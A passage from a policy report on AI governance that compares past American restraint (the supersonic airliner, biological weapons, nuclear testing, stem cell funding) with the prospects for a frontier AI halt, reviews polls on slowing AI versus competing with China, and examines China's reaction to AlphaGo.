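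The national mood had also changed. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, in 1963, after the Soviet successes in space and the supposed missile gap, Americans saw any field they did not lead as a possible threat. By the end of the decade, the Vietnam War had led them to doubt the government's judgement. Concorde was much closer to service in 1971 than in 1963, but it had less influence on Congress.

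Later events gave Congress no reason to regret the vote. A Soviet Tu-144 airliner broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The Tu-144 began carrying passengers only in November 1977, and the Soviet Union grounded it soon after a fatal accident in 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

The case only partly resembles a halt, because Congress withdrew a subsidy without promising that the United States would not build such an aircraft. Boeing was free to continue with its own money. Senator Barry Goldwater still saw a resemblance to weapons decisions, complaining that some of the scientists who opposed the airliner had used the same scare techniques against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

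### Biological weapons after 1969

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. Until then, American doctrine had relied on the stockpile to deter a biological attack by threatening one in return. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon explained that nobody had reviewed the policy for more than 15 years and that its objectives had become unclear. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) had set out the options two weeks before the announcement.

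The columnist Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, calls Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons a sop to public opinion during the Vietnam War, and adds that he privately saw little military use in them. If so, he gave up something he did not much value. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack without a biological stockpile. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but allowed defensive research.

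#### What happened at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a closed military site called Compound 19. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news emerged. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October and a fuller one early in 1980. American analysts then rechecked their satellite pictures and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat.

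The evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. An American intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site, according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but did not think the evidence showed current production. The Central Intelligence Agency asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the reports. He doubted them, and in the late 1980s he still found the Soviet account plausible.

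The American government first responded diplomatically, asking Moscow for more information and raising its concern at an 87-nation conference in Geneva reviewing the convention, as Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported. Its response became much more hostile under Ronald Reagan. Officials cited Sverdlovsk alongside claims that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", on people in Southeast Asia. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan listed the convention among several agreements the Soviet Union had violated.

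Those who wanted a military response to Sverdlovsk asked for chemical weapons, which Nixon had not given up, rather than biological ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* cited Sverdlovsk in support of Reagan's plan to modernise American chemical arms. It stressed that the government was not trying to match Soviet offensive capabilities and wanted the new weapons partly to lay the groundwork for a verifiable ban. Eisenhower had similarly responded to public concern during the nuclear test moratorium by spending on missiles, without resuming the tests he had promised to stop.

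#### A worse breach than anyone had proved

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then the Russian president, told George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were right. Meselson visited Sverdlovsk that year and again in 1993, and found that nearly all the victims he could place had been inside a narrow plume downwind of Compound 19. The anthrax had escaped because maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. Ken Alibek, who had been deputy director of the Soviet programme before defecting, described an effort larger than Reagan's officials had alleged. After the accident the Soviets built a plant in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

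The American limit therefore survived more than a decade of large-scale Soviet cheating. Thierer, who used this convention to argue against AI treaties, is right that it did not restrain Moscow. But American policy had never depended on Soviet compliance. Nixon renounced the weapons before there was a treaty, for reasons that remained valid whether or not the Soviets built them. In 1961, by contrast, Kennedy's main reason for not testing was that the Soviets were not testing either.

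Uncertainty about whether the Soviets were cheating also helped American restraint hold. If photographs of the plant in Kazakhstan had appeared on American television in 1983, the demand for an equivalent might have been hard to resist. Investigators later failed to substantiate the claims about yellow rain, which gave sceptics a reason to distrust the other accusations. The Defense Intelligence Agency conceded, in a booklet accusing the Soviets of an offensive programme, that peaceful and military disease research look virtually the same. A government that is unsure whether its rival has cheated has less evidence to show its public and more reason to wait. This uncertainty limited domestic pressure to build such weapons in the 1980s, but it also left Americans unprepared for a real threat.

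### Nuclear testing since 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing as a matter of presidential policy, much as it did in the later stages of the 1958–61 moratorium.

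India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The United States responded with sanctions and diplomacy. These countries were catching up with weapons the United States had possessed for decades, and none came close to overtaking it. Russia had stopped testing before the United States did, and China stopped in 1996, so the two rivals that mattered most to American planners appeared to be observing the same limit.

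The government also had a substitute for explosive tests, built partly on the large store of data from more than 1,000 past explosions. Weapons laboratories combine this data with computer simulations, experiments using very powerful lasers, and tests on small amounts of nuclear material that never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They use the results to judge each year whether the existing weapons still work. The programme costs billions of dollars, but it gives those with the strongest professional reason to demand explosive tests another way to do their job.

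A ban on nuclear tests also preserves the advantage of the country with the most test data. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. American leaders can therefore defend the ban even to voters who care only about staying ahead, whereas few of the arguments for the 1958 moratorium would have appealed to such voters.

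#### Trump's instruction of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He later said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing and that he did not want the United States to be the only country not testing, according to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). North Korea's last known nuclear explosion was eight years earlier, and Pakistan's was 27 years earlier.

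It was unclear what Trump had ordered. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it regularly does so without nuclear explosions. Some people expected nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

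The main publicly announced experiment since then used chemical explosives, which the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons, set off underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) gave the purpose as improving the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the United States had resumed nuclear explosions. But Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted after the blast that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would.

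The experiment imitated a method of hiding an underground nuclear test. In an ordinary test the bomb sits tightly against the rock, which carries a strong seismic signal. Exploding it inside a large cavity weakens, or *decouples*, the signal. The Americans hollowed out a space about 300 metres down, set off a conventional charge in it and recorded the result with seismometers and other sensors. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China is secretly carrying out decoupled nuclear tests. TSN's *В США начались внезапные ядерные испытания* adds that Washington has published data on a suspicious explosion at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site.

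Better detection could protect the moratorium by showing that a suspected test was an earthquake or a mining blast, but it could also end the moratorium by proving that a test took place. Other countries may misread even an experiment of this sort. TSN, a Ukrainian news outlet, ran its accurate account of the chemical blast under a headline announcing that sudden nuclear tests had begun in the United States.

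This limit has held for 34 years, including the first year of a president who said that rivals gave him reason to drop it. The delay in dropping it may be due to the laboratories' substitute, the advice Losey reported, or the time it takes to prepare an explosion. If preparation time is the only reason, this may soon become a case in which restraint failed.

### Stem cells and the South Korean claims

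On 9 August 2001 George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if scientists had created the cell lines by that date. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. Companies, universities and states could still pay for work on new lines, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on it.

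In 2004 the South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. On 19 May 2005 his team announced 11 more lines, genetically matched to patients aged two to 56. California Healthline's *Creation of Genetically Matched Embryonic Stem Cell Lines Could Affect Congressional Debate* reported the view that the announcement might influence Congress. Five days later the House voted 238 to 194 to loosen Bush's limit.

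#### How much did the claims matter?

WORLD's *Stemming the Asian tide* argued that the announcement had hurried the bill past the committee where it had waited for months and onto the floor. The magazine quoted Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, who found the timing suspicious. Nolan (2005), in *Stem Cell Debate at Critical Juncture*, suggested that this might be "just-in-time politicking". But WORLD accepted that members had been expecting a vote. Supporters had introduced similar bills in earlier Congresses, and states funding their own research had added to the pressure.

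Some supporters of the bill did point to South Korea. One House member, in a statement in Vote Smart's *Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2005* (2005), cited the announcement as a sign of how far that country was going and warned that the United States was in danger of falling behind. The member also conceded that the bill had "nothing to do with cloning", which was central to Hwang's claim. In July a senator warned that each day of delay was a day for America "to lose ground to Korea, Singapore, Britain" and others (Congressional Record, 2005), but placed more weight on the patients waiting for cures.

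The House debate opened with personal and moral arguments rather than arguments about competition. In the Congressional Record's *Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2005* (2005), Joe Barton, a Texas Republican with an almost perfect anti-abortion voting record, said he supported the bill because of his father's diabetes and his brother's death from cancer. Jim Langevin, a Democrat paralysed since he was 16, said he believed he would walk again. Mike Pence objected to making taxpayers fund the destruction of embryos. Bart Stupak also opposed the bill, using the language of competition to ask why the country should not lead the world in ethics.

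A university inquiry in Seoul found in the winter of 2005–06 that Hwang had fabricated his results, but House support for the bill barely fell. The Senate passed the bill in July 2006 by 63 to 37. Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency, and 235 House members voted to override him, only three fewer than had voted for the bill in 2005. This suggests that most supporters had reasons other than fear of South Korea. The test is rough, because politicians dislike reversing a recorded vote, so the numbers may understate how much Hwang's claims mattered in May 2005.

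The limit held because the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and the House was 51 votes short. The Congressional Record's *Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2007* (2007) shows that the Senate took up the subject again in April 2007. Bush vetoed that bill too. The supposed South Korean lead had not ended the restriction, but Barack Obama lifted it in March 2009, soon after he became president.

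### What the cases have in common

Each time restraint held, its disadvantages were small or bearable. Airlines could keep flying ordinary jets, biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and private donors could pay for stem cell research. The laboratories' work on the stockpile is the most developed substitute because it serves the same purpose as the forbidden activity, as well as answering the demand for action.

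However, a country may abandon restraint even when it would lose little by keeping it. Kennedy's scientific advisers had told him there was no urgent technical need to test in 1961, but he ordered tests within days of the Soviet announcement. The clearest difference from the cases where restraint held is that the main rival openly abandoned a limit both sides had been keeping. The Soviet Union hid its biological programme, and India and Pakistan had never joined the Americans in a moratorium.

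The power to block a change helped restraint hold in two cases. The Senate could stop the airliner against the president's wishes, and Bush could veto the stem cell bill against the wishes of Congress. Truman and Kennedy could also have kept their limits, at least for a time, but chose not to. Such power protects a limit only while the person or body that has it wants to keep the limit. It also matters whether abandoning restraint requires new legislation. Congress had to vote for more money to continue the airliner program, whereas a president can order a nuclear test without a new law.

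Prestige alone did not overturn any of these limits, although it had been enough to start the airliner project. Security threats did more damage, in 1950 and 1961, but the American limit on biological weapons survived even though the Soviet biological programme was a grave threat.

| Case | What the rival did | Main stake | Substitute for the forbidden thing | Who could keep the limit alone | Result |
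|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Tested an atomic bomb | Security | More atomic bombs | President | Proposal for restraint rejected |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Openly resumed tests | Security and prestige | Missiles, existing weapons | President | Ended |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Flew its own aircraft | Prestige and trade | Ordinary jets | Either chamber of Congress | Held |
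| Biological weapons, after 1979 | Cheated in secret | Security | Nuclear and chemical arms, defensive research | President | Held |
| Nuclear testing since 1992 | Smaller powers tested; China accused of secret tests | Security | Simulation and laboratory work | President | Held so far |
| Stem cell funding, 2005–06 | Claimed a breakthrough, falsely | Prestige and medicine | Private and state money | President, with a third of one chamber | Held until 2009 |
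| OpenAI's safety framework, 2025 | No single event | Market position | None obvious | The company | Loosened in advance |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | No single event | Market position | Published plans and risk reports | The company | Dropped |

The table's eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four or five conditions that tend to occur together. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so eight cases can cover at most half of the combinations. The entries are also matters of judgement. Nixon would have put national defence in the airliner's row, and accepting that would weaken the contrast between prestige and security.

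The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The report includes these cases because their limits famously broke or survived, so they are a poor guide to how often limits survive. People have largely forgotten the proposals for restraint that officials dropped at the first sign of foreign competition, before they became policy, and limits that no rival ever tested are hard to find. The cases are also not independent of one another, since all eight are American and several involve the same Soviet rival. A different eight could produce a more hopeful or gloomier table.

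Whether a limit held also depends on when one judges it. In 1960 the test moratorium would have seemed to be surviving the missile-gap alarm, and in 2008 the stem cell rule would have looked secure. The biggest difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that none of the limits that held involved a rival that had openly taken the lead in a technology Americans thought decisive for their security. Truman thought he might face such a rival in 1950, and he went ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

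## Do voters still want a slowdown if China does not slow down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and when pollsters ask them to weigh caution against competition with China, most choose caution. These answers are limited evidence of support for a halt, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down, or want it to do so only if China does the same. After a foreign breakthrough, a halt would depend on people who accept slower development even while a rival continues. Pollsters have asked less often whether people would accept this, and they have usually asked about stricter rules, not a halt.

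### Speed and regulation

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. Sixty-four per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent said it was "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

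A few weeks earlier, only half of 1,502 registered voters had said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll's sponsor had a stake in the result. It was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whose failed campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed. But the poll found less concern than the AP's, so the sponsor is unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from wording and sampling.

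Majorities also want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent too much. In May 2026, 77 per cent of 1,002 registered voters said government action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm and 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to workers. But a worker who fears losing a job may want retraining or limits on layoffs without having an opinion on how large a model companies may train.

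At the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it. This is closer to a question about a halt, but the reported result does not take China into account.

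Support for a slowdown also depends on how pollsters ask. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71 per cent of respondents to a 2023 national survey agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", but only 49 per cent said the pace was too fast. At least a fifth therefore supported slowing AI development without calling it too fast, perhaps because people tend to agree with statements put to them. Asking people to choose between two opposed options avoids this problem. In a 2023 poll that did so, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for a more cautious approach.

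The AI Policy Institute's later work suggests that this caution has limits. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, and a halt on frontier training is closer to a ban than to required safeguards.

### When the question mentions China

Several pollsters have set caution against competition:

- The AI Policy Institute did so in June 2024, seven months before R1, and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* published the results.
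- Fox's pollsters did so in December 2025, as Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes.
- The polling firm Change Research did so twice, and Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, its head of product, summarised both polls without giving percentages.
- America's New Majority Project, which publishes polls with notes on how to use the results, did so in an undated survey.

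| Reported by | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | June 2024, 1,040 people | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | Careful: 75% in each party |
| Swartz | March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful: about 80% |
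| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Undated | Limits on AI, or development as quickly as possible, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | Limits: 50%; speed: 33% |

The Fox and TIME questions make it easier to choose caution because neither specifies that caution would put the United States behind, so respondents could reasonably assume that it would stay ahead anyway. Change Research's April 2026 question is a better test because it includes the possible loss of the lead, though "potentially" giving up a lead is milder than having lost it.

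In another question from the 2024 poll, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23 per cent wanted it to race to outpace China. Voters who picked the first option were choosing restraint while the United States had the lead, and a foreign breakthrough would take that lead away.

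Voters also want their country to lead. In spring 2025, 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND read this as agreement with the White House that AI is a race the country must win, but the questions did not ask what people would give up to lead. The industry lobby TechNet (2025) found 69 per cent very or somewhat concerned that other countries were moving faster, but its question called this a potential threat to America's "long term security and global leadership", which most people would say concerned them.

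Change Research's March 2025 poll found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping the American lead. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults that summer found a similar pattern. Between 59 and 69 per cent agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, while 77 to 84 per cent agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance (RCR Wireless News, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). Advocates on either side can therefore cite a majority, and only questions that force a choice show which aim voters put first.

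An Associated Press poll in October 2026 asked adults to rate the importance of several aims. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly.

### Experiments with a Chinese threat

America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how a shock might change minds, because it asked the same people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who preferred limits on rapid development fell from 66 to 50 per cent, and the share who preferred speed rose from 19 to 33 per cent, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17.

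The poll had no comparison group, so the size of the change is uncertain. Some respondents may have guessed what the pollster was looking for, while others may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent. Limits still had more support, but respondents had seen only one written prompt, without the falling share prices and televised reactions from senators that a real shock could bring.

An earlier experiment found almost no effect. In a 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news items, or none. One item quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements:

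- The United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this may worsen an arms race.
- It should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this means giving up some American advantages.

The call to stay ahead hardly changed the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. But all participants, even the comparison group that was given no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. This was a milder version of the message, so the experiment probably underestimates the effect of a first alarm.

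Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating, and answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. But only 29 per cent of those who agreed with cooperating also agreed with investing more. A government that signed a halt and then increased military spending would therefore probably seem consistent to some voters but not to most supporters of cooperation.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Across all countries, respondents chose proposals that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than the reverse, and Americans' preference was among the strongest. But Americans had no clear preference between national and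 international rules. Fox's May 2026 poll likewise found 51 per cent for coordinating with other countries and 49 per cent for acting independently, with 6 in 10 Republicans favouring independent action.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety before innovation. These groups are closer than the average voter is to the politicians and journalists who set the tone after Sputnik. Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell anyone that a rival would carry on regardless, so their 12 points measure a general preference, not how much of it would remain after a shock.

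One small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did describe a Chinese breakthrough. About half of its 42 participants, who came from a LessWrong chat group, first imagined being the American president and hearing the news from advisers. In the pilot's results, they put the chance of the two countries ever pausing AI together at 19 per cent, while the others put it at 13 per cent. With about 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, and participants were forecasting what governments would do, not saying what they wanted.

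Fear of AI may not always lead people to favour restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This is only a correlation, but some people who find AI dangerous may conclude that their own army should have it, and a rival's breakthrough would give them a reason.

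### Did R1 or K3 change opinion?

The polls taken before and after R1 show no large change in opinion, though they used different questions and could not detect a small one. Before R1, three-quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful approach to being first. Four months after it, 77 per cent of respondents to an Axios Harris poll said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

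Fox did repeat one question, and in December 2025 it found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. R1 came out during those two years, but chatbots also spread into schools and workplaces, so the poll cannot isolate R1's effect. Still, the rise suggests that a strong Chinese model did not make Americans less worried about AI.

Daily polling could separate such events. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated poll that asks Americans every day how strongly they support or oppose developing AI. The paper came out the month before R1, so it has no results for R1.

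The figures around K3 are also steady. In January 2026, 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right and 6 per cent thought it too slow, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). The Associated Press figures for October were similar, at 64, 27 and 8 per cent. In the 2023 survey, 19 per cent were unsure, and 60 per cent of the rest said "too fast". A shift of a few points after K3 could not be detected, because two polls taken a few weeks apart that autumn differed by 14 points.

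The numbers could also have stayed steady because two effects cancelled out. K3 may have made some people want to hurry while the Hugging Face attack and the later calls for pacing made others want to slow down.

R1 and K3 may have had little effect partly because many Americans already believed that China was ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, three weeks before K3. In it, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent called them equal and 33 per cent were unsure. The belief that China was ahead was wrong by most measures, since the leading American models were months ahead. Americans held a similar belief in the 2018 survey, in which 52 per cent rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world and 46 per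 cent said the same of American research.

A third of the public thus thought China was ahead, the kind of belief that had shocked Americans in 1957, but there was still no majority for racing. Pew found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats. People who were unsure who was ahead are probably easier to alarm, because politicians do not have to overcome a settled view.

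### Were the midterms a vote on AI?

Voters had a more direct say in November 2026, when 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, according to *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that voters were objecting to more than power bills and want a pause on AI development itself. He founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI, so he has an interest in this interpretation.

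The evidence mostly suggests that people oppose AI data centres because of local and environmental concerns. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why MAGA and the Left Are Both Turning on AI Data Centers* (2026) cites an NBC News poll with SurveyMonkey in which 69 per cent of respondents, including 57 per cent of Republicans, opposed an AI data centre in their area. Residents mentioned electricity bills, water, land and the lack of a local say. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reported growing concern about AI's environmental effects.

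Opposition to data centres has also risen fast. The share of Americans against a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 per cent in January to 50 per cent in October, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). General views on the speed of AI barely changed over the same months, which suggests people were reacting to the buildings. AI came last of the 13 issues in the September poll for Bores's organisation.

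The governors' races do not settle the matter. Krueger points out that Greg Abbott lost Texas to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a moratorium on data centres, and that Kelly Ayotte won re-election in New Hampshire after adopting the idea. But Shivaram (2026) reported in *Trump's pro-data center stance is putting pressure on Republicans ahead of midterms* that Abbott had by then imposed a moratorium of his own, so he lost even though he, like Ayotte, had turned against new data centres.

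The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives some support to Krueger's argument. Backing for local bans on data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative, and only 6 per cent would allow data centres with no AI rules. Some opposition to data centres therefore seems to be a demand for rules about AI. But a third of the support for a ban disappeared once voters had a milder option, and a pause on AI is stricter than a ban on one local data centre.

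Krueger also says that most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. If so, the public would go further than many campaigners, since Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes leading advocates, including Krueger, who want a pause that depends on other countries joining. But the pause in question would last only until Congress acts, so supporting it does not commit anyone to holding back for years while Chinese models improve.

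### What polls can tell a government before a shock

Polls show fairly clearly that, before any Sputnik moment, voters prefer caution, Republicans and older people care more about leading, and few people choose their candidate because of AI. A president could therefore doubt politicians who claimed, the day after a Chinese AI release, that the country was demanding a race. Eisenhower's government had similar evidence in October 1957 and overlooked it.

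Polls are poor at forecasting how opinion will change in the months after a shock. The first polls after Sputnik suggested that the public was calm, but by early 1958 politicians and a failed American rocket launch had made people more afraid of Soviet missiles. A poll question cannot reproduce those months, and respondents who accept a Chinese lead as a possibility may feel differently when newspapers report it as a fact.

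Whether a policy keeps its majority also depends on how much support it starts with. The China prompt cut support for limits by 16 points. If a real breakthrough cut opposition to building superintelligence by the same amount, it would fall from 58 to 42 per cent. The two polls used different questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a policy with a modest majority could lose it even if the public's general preference for caution did not change.

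Distrust could make support for a slowdown fall more steeply. In the same survey that used the China prompt, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. If a strong Chinese model came out during a joint halt, many voters would probably suspect cheating before anyone had checked. The main protection would be evidence from inspectors whom voters of both parties believed. Trust in government at home matters too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more willing to support slowing or banning AI, yet 63 per cent of voters in Fox's January poll had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

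Pollsters could cheaply reduce this uncertainty by telling a random half of a large national sample that a Chinese model had overtaken the best American ones during a halt, then asking everyone whether the United States should continue the halt. They could also vary whether China had signed the agreement and whether one party or both defended it, which would show which of these mattered most. None of the experiments above did this with a representative sample.

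## Would a shock work the same way in China?

An international halt on frontier AI would need China as well as the United States, so a sudden American advance would test Chinese leaders too. The nearest precedent is AlphaGo, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched the games online, according to an essay by Gabriele de Seta. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, who is Chinese, in Wuzhen in eastern China. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

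### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

The claim that AlphaGo gave China a Sputnik moment comes from people close to the government's AI plan. Two professors who had advised on the plan told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians, AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reports. The entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee popularized the idea in his book *AI Superpowers*, dating the moment to Ke Jie's defeat, but conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

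The dates support only part of the claim. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) list the official plans of those years, and CyberBRICS, a research project on digital policy, adds the draft Five-Year Plan:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | The Made in China 2025 plan promotes robotics and smart manufacturing |
| July 2015 | The Internet Plus plan includes support for leading AI companies |
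| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; the draft Five-Year Plan makes AI a key project |
| May 2016 | A three-year plan sets a target for the AI market of hundreds of billions of yuan |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" joins the state's list of science megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

Ke's defeat came too late to explain much. AI was already a megaproject, a status that brings substantial funding, and the State Council dated its plan 8 July, about six weeks after the match, which is very little time to draft a document that many ministries had to agree on. Lee's defeat could explain more, because officials gave AI much more prominence in the following year. But the two 2015 plans came before that match, and officials must have been working on the Five-Year Plan for some time before they published the draft.

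Some of the people behind the 2017 plan had other reasons for wanting one. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued for a national AI programme in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), published after Lee's defeat. The article mentioned AlphaGo as a notable breakthrough but gave more weight to demand from cities, factories and hospitals. More than 330 Chinese cities were already trying to become "intelligent cities", and the academy had been expanding its research on them. The government later put Pan in charge of the plan's advisory committee. He fits Kingdon's description of an advocate who has a proposal ready when a policy window opens.

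The science ministry also stood to gain. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that a ministry with waning influence was using AI to stay relevant. Rogier Creemers called the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", because it had many loosely connected aims instead of one clear goal. Private companies such as Baidu and Alibaba had been investing in AI for years, and New America judged that the government was mostly following a trend they had started. Local governments were acting too, and Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared.

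AlphaGo probably affected Chinese AI policy much as Sputnik affected American space policy, by changing the timing and size of programmes that already partly existed. The plan's opening pages give a broader reason for urgency, describing AI as a new focus of international competition that the leading developed countries treat as a major strategy for national security. Ding also found signs that Chinese planners used American AI strategy as a reference point for their own. If that is still true, an announcement from Washington could alarm Beijing as much as a new model from an American company.

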